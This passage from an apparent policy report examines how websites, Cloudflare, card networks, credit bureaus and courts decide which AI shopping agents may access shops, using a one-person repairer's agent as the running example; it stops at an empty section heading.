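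Mozilla opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the smaller browsers Brave and Vivaldi. Today anyone can write a browser that follows the public standards, and most websites will work in it because they can't verify what software a visitor is using. With attestation, a new browser would also need an attester to vouch for it. The obvious attesters were Google, Apple and Microsoft, which all make their own browsers. Somebody using Linux on a home-built computer might have had no attester.

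The engineers had foreseen this and suggested a "holdback", in which a small share of devices would act, for a given website, as if they couldn't produce a token. A website that refused visitors without tokens would then lose some ordinary Chrome users too. But the holdback was only an idea under evaluation, and a small one might not have worked. With a holdback of 5% and the same m of 50, a website where every honest visitor could otherwise supply a token would lose 2.5 by refusing visitors without one. If refusing them saved it 10 in abuse, it would still do so. The holdback would have to exceed 20% to change its decision, and the website would then have to let in so many visitors without tokens that attestation would be much less useful.

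Google withdrew the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps. Apple devices have been able to produce hardware-backed tokens since 2022, though Apple designed them to protect visitors' privacy.

Web Environment Integrity could also have let shops block AI agents from their ordinary web pages, even when the agents had valid credentials. The repairer's agent would have been especially unlikely to get a token because its code had been altered.

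### From malware checks to fees

When Steve Jobs announced in October 2007 that outside developers would be able to write iPhone apps, he attributed the delay to the need to protect users from malware, and spoke favourably of requiring digital signatures. The App Store opened the following July, openly charging a 30% commission on paid apps. Apple extended the commission to sales inside apps in 2009, and in 2011 required publishers who sold subscriptions in their apps to offer them through its payment system. Apple could enforce these rules without new technology, because the signature check that blocks malware also blocks an app whose developer won't pay. Apple later used the same check to remove ICEBlock from its own store and iTorrent from a competitor's.

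This isn't inevitable, as Apple's own computers show. Macs have checked the signatures of downloaded apps since 2012, and Apple now scans those apps for malware before notarising them. Developers pay the same $99 a year as they do for the iPhone. Yet Apple takes no commission on Mac software sold outside its store, and Mac owners can override the check. People had been installing Mac software from any source for decades before Apple introduced the check, and a developer who disliked a new fee could have told customers how to bypass it, whereas the iPhone initially had no bypass.

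Android's register currently looks more like the Mac's. Developers pay $25 once and no commission, and the advanced flow provides an override. Google can make that override harder to use in a later update, when developers may have little leverage left. A shop or payment company that introduces agent credentials to stop fraud will also be able to tighten its rules later. Agent developers would do best to insist on a lasting override and written limits on fees and grounds for revocation while most agents still work without a credential.

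## Web Bot Auth and Cloudflare's list of signed agents

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, is a protocol that lets AI agents and other automated visitors sign their requests to websites. Anyone can start using it without permission, whereas developers need an account with Apple before they can put an app on other people's iPhones. The operator of an agent makes a key pair, publishes the public key at a web address and starts signing. Cloudflare also keeps a list of agents it has vetted, and most of the power to exclude agents comes from that list.

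Websites have mostly recognised bots by name or by IP address. A bot can give its name in a line of the request called the User-Agent, but any other program can copy that name. The IP address is the number of the network connection the request comes from. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that relying on IP addresses puts small bots at a disadvantage, because they often share an address with strangers or have to change it, and then they lose any reputation they had built up. A repairer who runs an agent on a laptop, sometimes at home and sometimes in the van, has the same problem.

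### One signed request, step by step

Suppose the repairer's agent opens the pump page of the parts shop. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, define three extra headers (labelled lines in the request) for this purpose. Here they are with invented values:

| Part of the request | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | The page "/pumps" at parts-shop.example | Any browser would send this too |
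| Signature-Agent | The address pump-agent.example | Tells the shop where to find the agent's public key |
| Signature-Input: covered parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | Lists what the agent signed: the shop's domain name and the address of the key |
| Signature-Input: created, expires | 10:00 and 10:05 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Signature-Input: keyid | A fingerprint of the public key | Picks one key if the address offers several |
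| Signature-Input: tag | "web-bot-auth" | Marks what the signature is for |
| Signature | A long number | The signature itself |

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software joins the covered parts and the other Signature-Input values into one text and signs it with the private key.
2. It sends the request with the three headers.
3. The shop's server reads the address in Signature-Agent. If it doesn't already have the key, it fetches a file of public keys from a fixed location at that address. A company that filters the shop's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
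4. The server finds the key that matches the fingerprint, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The shop decides how to treat the visitor.

Sometimes the server can't finish the check, for example because the key file won't load. Meunier and Major advise sites to count this as neither a pass nor a failure, since a short outage at the operator's end doesn't mean the agent is dishonest.

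The shop's server can save the key for later visits, but it must also save the address the key came from. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key at one address, wait for the shop to save it, and then use it to sign a request that gives OpenAI's address. The shop would recognise the key and mistake the fraudster for OpenAI.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, write that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop can make a good guess about the operator if the address is at a well-known company's domain. With an unknown address like the repairer's, the shop learns only that this is the same visitor as last month, but it can now keep a record of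 how that visitor behaves.

In its minimum form, the signature covers the shop's domain name and the address of the key, but nothing about the order. Anyone who obtains the request could reuse the signature with different contents at the same shop until it expires. Changing "2 pumps" to "20 pumps" would not invalidate the signature unless the agent had also signed a fingerprint of the order, which is optional. Encryption keeps the request from most outsiders, but a company that relays the shop's traffic can read it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare's sample code uses five minutes.

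The protocol has no issuer, so nobody can refuse the repairer a key or cancel it. It has no real revocation either. If a thief copies the private key, the repairer can delete the public key from the file, but shops will keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The protocol also doesn't try to stop a spammer whom every shop has blocked from setting up a new address and starting again.

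Privacy is a weak point for very small operators. Every shop sees the same address, so shops that compare their records can link the repairer's visits. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person and suggest using one that represents a company or a role, but in a one-person business these are nearly the same. The repairer could use a separate address for each shop, but then a good record at one shop wouldn't count at the next.

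### How Cloudflare decides whom to list

In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced a category called "signed agents" for agents that mostly took directions from end users, complied with Cloudflare's policy, and ran on a platform that signed their requests with Web Bot Auth. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide browsers that agents operate remotely.

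Cloudflare has since merged the category into its older list of verified bots. It labels a service "intermediary" if many people can direct it, and a bot "direct" if it has a single operator, as the repairer's does. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires both kinds to identify themselves reliably, for which Web Bot Auth is one of several accepted methods. They must also keep to a reasonable request rate, obey robots.txt (a file in which site owners state what bots may do) and not evade owners' wishes in other ways.

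Cloudflare has to use judgement to apply the second condition, and it has an interest in some of the decisions. It sells a remote browser, Browser Rendering, which is on the same list as Browserbase and Anchor Browser and competes with them. Those two companies therefore depend on a competitor's opinion of their conduct. There is no sign that Cloudflare has abused this position, and it admitted both companies in the first group.

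Applicants fill in a form and wait for a review. In October 2026, Cloudflare still told rejected applicants to contact its support staff to learn the reason. By November, it promised to show the reason in their account, and it had added a rule that lets it withdraw verified status from all of an organisation's bots after repeated violations. The rule is a sensible response to a company that runs one well-behaved bot for appearances while profiting from another that misbehaves. But one decision about a large host could affect thousands of customers who did nothing wrong.

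Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's traffic samples. If an order takes 50 requests (an invented figure), the repairer's two orders a month come to 100 requests, far below the monthly minimum of about 30,000. The current criteria don't mention a minimum. Agent Community, a group of independent developers, describes the programme as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web, which seems a fair description. The repairer has to apply alone, whereas people who use ChatGPT agent benefit from its listing without applying. Chan and colleagues had warned that people who run their own agents might be pushed towards a large host in this way.

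Cloudflare doesn't automatically block an agent for being unlisted, but the agent lacks the exemption that Cloudflare's default bot settings have traditionally given verified bots, even if its signature is valid. The site's filters might then let it through, make it pass a test or block it. Site owners on every plan can set their own policy for AI agents, including verified ones, but some finer controls cost more. A rule that singles out agents using Web Bot Auth requires an Enterprise plan, according to Cloudflare's technical reference page *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*.

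In late 2025, roughly a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare's network. If all of them turned away unlisted agents, and each site mattered equally to the repairer, s in the loss formula would be about 0.2. With V = 1,000 and r = 0.9, the loss would be 20. Cloudflare alone therefore can't shut anyone out of the agent economy. The risk would grow if other networks copied its list, or if the shops most important to a trade were all Cloudflare customers.

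### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a way to share this power. A registry in its format is a plain text file with one web address per line, each leading to an agent's keys. Anyone can write one and post it online or email it. A site's server can load several registries and check each one. For example, a trade association could list its members' agents, and a university could list research bots.

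The files contain addresses rather than keys, so the shop still fetches each key from the agent's own address. The keeper of a list can leave an agent out, but can't insert a false key to impersonate it. A careless list keeper is therefore less dangerous than a careless certificate authority. A spammer who gets onto the least strict list can enter shops that use it, but only under the spammer's own address.

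Operators can also publish an "agent card" with a name, a contact, a purpose and an expected request rate. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a June draft from Cloudflare and Amazon staff, defines the format. Operators write these cards themselves, so a site has to decide whether to believe them. Amazon plans to give each business that uses its AgentCore browser a separate key. A site could then block one misbehaving AgentCore customer without blocking the others.

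Open lists will do little for the repairer if most shops never load one. Suppose 95 of 100 parts shops keep Cloudflare's default settings, and only the other five load an excellent list published by a repairers' association. Getting onto the association's list would give the repairer access to five shops, while getting onto Cloudflare's would give access to at least 95. Browsers' root stores work in much the same way, because few users change them.

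Suppose that 40 of the shops rent their online store from one software platform, and the platform loads the association's list for all of them. The repairer gains 40 shops at once, though none of their owners has ever looked at a list. Competition between a few companies that choose defaults therefore seems a more realistic check on Cloudflare than thousands of shopkeepers checking lists carefully. The shared format helps because a shop could take its settings along when it moves to another network, as Cloudflare predicts customers will.

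### The argument in the IETF working group

The IETF approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. Its charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search crawlers, archivers, AI training crawlers and agents that act for users. Under the charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and its scope excludes identifying end users and tracking bots' reputations.

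The group met in Montréal twelve days later. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several participants asked what problem the protocol was meant to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question instead. One of the chairs, David Schinazi, concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

Mark Nottingham warned that bots would build up reputations, which could centralise the field around a few of them. A shop that has seen ten million well-behaved requests from ChatGPT agent has good evidence about that agent but almost none about the repairer's, which can't get access without a record and so can't build one. John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation systems have had three decades to develop and still aren't perfect. Anyone may run a mail server, but the big providers often treat messages from a new one as spam, and many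 people have given up running their own and moved to a big provider.

The standard leaves out reputation, but anyone can still track it. The protocol gives shops no way to share their assessments of an agent, so each shop starts with only its own records. Cloudflare sees traffic to millions of sites and can judge an agent after a day. An open standard for identity could therefore make Cloudflare's private knowledge of agents' behaviour more valuable.

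Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, wanting to use a bot to see the prices an anonymous person would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can block it or show it better prices than everyone else gets. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling. According to slides that the IETF published from the meeting, sites would block their "opponents", with Walmart and Amazon among the examples. Nottingham notes in his later paper that sites already hide commercially sensitive information such as prices from some bots. Rescorla and Barnes have since proposed a variant in which a bot can show that it belongs to an accepted group without naming itself.

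Alissa Cooper asked whether site operators care about a bot's identity itself or only use it as a proxy for behaviour, and she called it a poor proxy. She is right about overload, because a site can slow down any visitor that sends 100 requests a second without knowing who it is. Nottingham agrees that this use doesn't require identity. But some bad behaviour becomes visible only over several visits. If an agent places orders and cancels them a week later, each visit looks fine, and a shop needs a lasting identifier to notice the pattern. A web address is enough, and it doesn't have to be tied to a legal name. This works only on agents that would lose something by changing their address, so it is better for rewarding honest agents than for catching dishonest ones.

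Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the protocol, admitted the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said they also wanted bots to have fair access. Gillmor doubted bots would get it. He argued that if sites and disguised bots keep trying to outwit each other anyway, the overall effect will be a fast lane for well-resourced operators.

The charter gave the group until April 2026 to send its main specifications to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards. In December 2025, the IETF's page for the group listed five drafts by individuals and none that the group had adopted. The group adopted the protocol draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026, and the steering group hadn't yet received it. The registry format was still a proposal by individuals. An operational guide, also meant to cover effects on the openness of the web, was due in August. The IETF (2026) agenda for the July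 meeting listed no such guide, only a short slot for a separate draft on good practice for crawlers.

Companies started using the protocol without waiting for the standard. OpenAI was signing requests from its Operator agent by May 2025, and Shopify, Vercel and Visa had implemented the protocol by that October. Cloudflare's list had been running for a year before the group adopted its first document.

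### The EFF's objections and the site owners' replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticized the project in June 2026, in a post that also appeared as Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*. The EFF supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but it objects that reliable identification also lets a site block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admit only approved bots, they can charge for approval, and researchers, archivists and new companies may not be able to afford it. Journalists investigating a company would need that company's permission to collect data from its public pages.

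Many readers disagreed, some angrily. One who has run websites since the early days of the web described spending thousands of hours on defences against AI companies' bots, and restricting the sites only after everything else had failed. Others pointed out that a site that closes because of its server bills is no use to researchers either. Techdirt's editor had not seen such heavy bot traffic, and a reader suggested that this was because the site serves small pages of text. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but the burden on some site owners is clearly real.

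A scraper can copy the name of a respected bot, which may then end up on block lists for the scraper's behavior. Signatures largely prevent this, so both site owners and the operators of honest bots have reason to want them. The EFF's post doesn't offer another way to prevent impersonation.

Signatures are less help against overload, because the worst scrapers disguise themselves as people and won't sign anything. A site that refused unsigned requests would lose its human visitors, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. The site still has to guess which unsigned visitors are bots, and the working group's charter excludes methods for doing that. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence of anything, and that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

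Sites may do so anyway, because signatures make a strict filter less risky. Today, a shop that tightens its filter risks blocking useful visitors such as Google's crawler or a customer's ChatGPT agent. Once these are on a list, the shop can tighten the filter without losing them, which raises c in the earlier model. The stricter filter will block more scrapers, but also the repairer's unlisted agent and some people who use unusual browsers or privacy tools.

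Site owners also argue that they have a right to choose their visitors. They can already put pages behind a login or a paywall, and several readers saw no reason why bots should have a right of entry. That argument is strong for a small site with a large server bill but weaker for a dominant shop that wants to stop people from comparing its prices, although Nottingham notes that some bots are powerful too. One reader suggested a compromise in which bots could lawfully ignore a site's refusal if they had a legitimate reason, such as the public interest, and published their identity and their reason. An archive could work under such a rule, but the Consumer Reports bot would still have to identify itself to the shop whose prices it was checking.

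## Payment networks and commercial agent registries

Visa and Mastercard have built their shopping schemes on Web Bot Auth, but they also require a shopping agent's developer to register with a card network before the network will vouch for the agent. Each network keeps its own directory of registered agents' keys, and its rules influence who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

### The pump order on Visa's network

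Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025. Suppose the repairer gives up on the laptop agent and orders the two pumps through a registered agent run by a large AI company. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, and an experimental guide for shops from Cloudflare describe roughly these steps:

1. The agent's developer registers with Visa, which adds the agent's public key to its directory.
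2. The repairer links a Visa card to the agent, proves that the card is theirs and sets limits, such as $300 until Friday.
3. The agent opens the pump page. Its signed request carries a tag that means "browsing" and a number that it will never use again.
4. The shop's server, or Cloudflare on the shop's behalf, gets the key from Visa's directory and checks the signature, the time and the tag. It rejects any number it has recently seen, so a thief can't reuse a copied request.
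5. The repairer approves the purchase with a passkey, which a phone typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for this shop and this amount.
6. The agent sends the order and the token in a request with the "paying" tag.
7. The shop passes the token to its usual payment processor. The repairer's bank can still decline the payment.

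The shop never receives the real card number, but it may learn a lot about the repairer. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) allows the agent, with the customer's consent, to pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number and a reference to the card account. Cloudflare's guide calls such details "the cleanest customer identifiers you'll ever get from a bot".

Visa decides who gets into its directory, although anyone can read the protocol and a shop can set its server to trust other directories too. So far, few purchases depend on Visa's decisions. When Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026, only four merchants were taking part, according to TinyFish.

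### Who can suspend an agent, and who pays for its mistakes

Visa's October 2026 rules allow it to disqualify a company that provides agents, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputed payments. If Visa disqualified the AI company in this example, all of that company's users, including the repairer, would lose this way of paying. The repairer's bank can also block the card.

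A customer can ask their bank to reverse a card payment, which is called a chargeback. If a thief takes over the repairer's account and orders through a registered agent with a valid token, the bank usually bears the loss. If the thief uses an unregistered agent that types the card number into the checkout, the shop usually bears it.

It is less clear who pays if the repairer's own agent orders 20 pumps instead of two. The shop pays unless it can show that the order matched the repairer's instructions. But under Visa's new rules, the cardholder is responsible for a registered provider's actions as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa hasn't said how banks should apply this in a dispute. The company that runs the agent owes nothing under card network rules, although it has the most control over how the agent interprets instructions.

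In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, also considers fraud fairly well covered and most other disputes unsettled. US law may not help consumers much either. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, divides payments into authorised and unauthorised. A consumer who gave an agent access may therefore count as having authorised a purchase they never wanted.

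Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, is similar. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can pay (Fourez 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). The agent can then enter a token in a shop's existing card form. The shop can also receive the contents of the basket, the customer's spending limit and the dates the permission is valid. The main difference is that Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so developers can't learn from them when Mastercard might suspend an agent. Banks and shops have to use rules written for human buyers to work out who bears a loss.

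Shops bear more of the fraud risk when an agent is unregistered, which gives them a reason to refuse such agents. In the earlier model, a shop with m = 50 and f = 10 began to refuse agents without credentials when c passed 0.8. If disputes cost the shop a fifth of its margin on honest orders from unregistered agents (an invented figure), m falls to 40 and the threshold falls to 0.75.

Cloudflare is making it easier for sites to refuse unregistered agents. Lohe and Allen describe a planned rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's bot defences, while the site keeps blocking most other automated visitors. In its guide, Cloudflare expects most shops to start by only recording the results of the checks, and to require a valid signature at the agent checkout within a week.

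### Experian's Agent Trust and wrong scores

Several companies now sell shops information about how an agent has behaved elsewhere, which a shop can't learn from a key in Visa's directory. They call this "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. One of these companies is Experian, one of the three large American credit bureaus.

Experian launched its Agent Trust service in April 2026. The service verifies a person and creates a lasting link between that person, their device and their agent. For each transaction, it issues a token that confirms the person's identity and includes an estimate of the fraud risk. Experian also keeps a registry in which each agent's score changes with its behaviour. Experian says businesses can use the scores to approve agents they know and to challenge or block those they can't verify (*Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, 2026).

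A score can also measure how profitable an agent is to a shop. Suresh suggests that shops track each agent's average order size, return rate and chargebacks, because a trustworthy agent may still be unprofitable. The repairer's agent, which buys two pumps at a time and sometimes has to return one, could score badly without having done anything wrong. Shops could then use a tool meant for catching fraud to avoid customers who earn them little.

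Scores can also be wrong. Suppose a fraudster hijacks the repairer's agent for a day and cancels dozens of orders. The repairer could normally start again with a new key, but Experian links each agent to the person behind it, so the bad record might follow the repairer to the next agent. Experian's product page doesn't describe any way for an operator to contest a score.

People in the United States have had rights over their credit files since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They can see what a bureau holds about them. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them and name the bureau. If the person disputes an entry, the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days, free of charge, and delete or correct anything it can't verify. Most negative entries must be removed after seven years. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that one person in five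 had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and that one in twenty had errors serious enough to risk worse terms on a loan.

It isn't clear whether the Act covers an agent's score. The repairer's lawyer could argue that a score tied permanently to a named person is information about that person. Experian's lawyer could reply that the score describes software, or a business, and that the Act protects only individuals. Even if the repairer won, the Act would help correct wrong facts but not a bad formula.

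EU law may offer individuals more protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision about a person if a lender relies heavily on the score. People can generally ask for a human to review such a decision, but companies can't.

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* argues that these registries recreate credit bureaus without the laws that restrain them. It proposes signed credentials that travel with the agent instead of centrally held scores, and a public log of every downgrade. The author is promoting a firm that sells part of the remedy, but the criticism is fair. A company that collects the evidence, calculates the score and sells the result has little reason to look for its own mistakes. A public log would have a cost, though, because the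 repairer's competitors could read about the downgrade too.

In Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, the title phrase means checks by each service, combined with limits on what any agent can do there, rather than a score. A service might cap spending, ask the person to confirm an unusual order and let them undo it. These limits work even if the agent has no credential, so a shop that uses them has less reason to turn the repairer away.

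### GLEIF's credential for organisations

Another approach is to prove which organisation sent an agent, without scoring it. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation. Financial regulators promoted it after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when banks struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed them money. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, manages the system and has added a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. In September 2026 GLEIF published a paper on using the verifiable LEI for agents' payments, which McConvey (2026) covered in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*.

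The credential passes authority down a chain. GLEIF approves an issuer, which checks an organization such as a hospital and signs a credential for it. The hospital's head of purchasing gets a credential for that role, and can then sign a narrower one that lets an agent buy parts worth up to $5,000 until the end of the month. A shop that trusts GLEIF's key can follow the signatures from the agent back to GLEIF, much as a browser follows a website's certificate back to a root key. If the head of purchasing leaves, the hospital can have the role credential revoked, and the shop should then reject the agent's credential too.

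A committee of more than 60 financial regulators and other public authorities oversees GLEIF, so it would be hard for a single company or government to capture it. Applicants can also choose between issuers. But all the issuers depend on one root of trust, which GLEIF controls, and GLEIF has to obey Swiss courts and sanctions law, just as SWIFT had to obey EU sanctions law.

Ordinary shoppers can't get a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Self-employed people can, but generally only if they are in a business register, and they must pay a yearly fee. About three million organisations have an LEI, while the United States alone has over 30 million small businesses. If shops required verifiable LEIs from every agent, they would exclude nearly all individuals and most small firms.

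### WikiLeaks and the list of terminated merchants

Payment companies have cut people off before. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing confidential American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it, though no court had ordered them to. A US senator had publicly urged companies to cut their ties with WikiLeaks, and PayPal cited a State Department letter that described the publication as illegal.

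WikiLeaks said in 2011 that it had lost 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. Supporters could still send bank transfers and, from June 2011, bitcoin. If the 95% figure is right, these routes replaced very little of the lost revenue, although some donations would probably have stopped anyway as public attention faded.

In July 2011 Valitor, which processed card payments in Iceland, ended its contract with DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks. DataCell sued, and Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in April 2013 that Valitor had to restore the service or pay a daily fine. In 2019 a lower court awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks' publishing company about $10 million in damages. DataCell had to wait nearly two years for the service, and it won because Valitor had broken a contract. An operator with no contract with the registry that blocks its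 agent couldn't bring the same claim.

Most exclusions by payment companies attract no such attention. Acquirers are the banks and payment companies that handle card payments for shops. When an acquirer drops a shop for fraud, too many chargebacks or certain other reasons, it has to enter the shop in MATCH, a database that Mastercard runs. Other acquirers have to check MATCH before they take on a shop. An entry normally stays for five years and includes the owners' names, so they can't get around it by starting a new company.

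Mastercard doesn't verify the entries in MATCH. Usually only the acquirer that made an entry can have it removed, and a shop may not learn it is listed until another acquirer turns it down. Acquirers can still accept listed shops, and some do for higher fees, but most have little to gain from taking the risk. Shared scores for agents could work the same way, with shops free to ignore a bad score but rarely doing so.

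### The payment firms' case and their rivals

Payment companies need some defence of this kind, because a fraudster who loses an account at one bank will try another. Chargeflow cites a Mastercard forecast that chargebacks will cost $36.9 billion worldwide in 2026 and $46.1 billion in 2029. Disputes over orders placed by agents also count against shops. In several regions, including the United States and the EU, Visa's monitoring programme applies to shops whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and at least 1.5% of their online card sales.

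Chargeflow gives the example of a shop where customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents place 20% of its orders and customers dispute 6% of those, the overall rate rises to 1.68%. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a real dispute rate for agents. But a shop could face penalties, or even end up in MATCH, because of other people's agents, so it has good reason to want to know who runs them.

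Visa and Mastercard also earn fees on payments, which gives them a strong reason to admit agents from an AI company with millions of users but very little reason to admit the agent of a repairer who spends $180 at a time.

Competition between networks gives developers some protection, because a developer that Visa rejects can still apply to Mastercard or American Express. Competition didn't protect WikiLeaks, which Visa and Mastercard cut off within about a day of each other.

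Stablecoins, digital tokens usually worth a dollar, let agents pay without a card network. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed stablecoin payment without needing a place in Visa's directory. Fortune (2026) lists Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe among x402's backers.

The buyer gives up protection in return. FBT Gibbons notes that an x402 payment settles instantly and that nobody has a right to reverse it, so the repairer could not get a chargeback if the pumps never arrived. Many stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens, typically when a court or government asks them to. Visa also settles stablecoin payments, at a rate of about $7 billion a year as of March 2026 (Visa, 2026), and is working with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402.

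Being able to pay in stablecoins also doesn't get an agent past a shop's bot filter. If the parts shop admits only agents listed in the card networks' directories, the repairer's agent won't reach the page where it could offer to pay.

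## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to send an agent

The repairer's agent could also try to avoid using a registry by opening the shop's website in the repairer's own browser, logged in as the repairer. The agent would look much like a customer to the shop. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops this way, and Amazon has gone to court to keep that agent out of its store.

### The complaint and the March injunction

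Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to its store about a year before suing the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and when these failed, it sued in November 2025.

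Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and its Californian counterpart. It alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself as an agent. It argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)). Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own devices, and that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing them advertisements, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. Amazon also had a competing interest, since it had its own shopping chatbot and was testing "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

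On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon hadn't given any, even if its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the platform. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it eight days later.

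### Why the court held that the user "accesses" Amazon

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on the right analogy, Stockopedia reports. In one possible analogy, the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

The court rejected that picture on 4 August because of the route the messages take. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets it out:

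1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the browser contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The court held that to "access" a computer means to enter it, and that the law applies to people and companies rather than tools. The user entered, with the Assistant's help. The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, since Amazon's interpretation might have made its own customers criminals. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

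The ruling covers only "access" under these two laws, and only on the evidence so far. The court found Amazon's anti-hacking claims unlikely to succeed but didn't dismiss them. Cooley points out that a company could still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely or if its own servers contacted the website directly. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, on that second ground, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

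### Amazon's remaining options

The ruling does not require Amazon to serve agents. Amazon may still use technical blocks, and a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) leaves it free to regulate access through its terms of service.

The court also left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Wilson Sonsini mentions interference with Amazon's property, interference with its contracts, and copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections. The property claim looks difficult. In 2000 a court stopped a company whose crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but in 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim because the defendant hadn't damaged or impaired any servers. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but for a contract claim Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted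 them or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that Comet's messages take a different route from the one the judges described, the anti-hacking claims could become much stronger.

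Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers saw a pop-up stating that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon couldn't have used robots.txt to block Muse, because the file addresses bots by name and Muse didn't give one, according to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

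If Amazon enforced its terms by closing accounts, the repairer could no longer order even by hand. That threat might be enough to make most people switch off their agents, even if Amazon couldn't reliably detect them. Websites typically look for signs of automation, such as a network address with a bad reputation or requests that come faster than a person could make them. An agent working in its user's own browser gives fewer of these signs. Developers and platforms keep adapting to each other, so neither can count on a lasting technical advantage.

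### How the ruling affects the need for credentials

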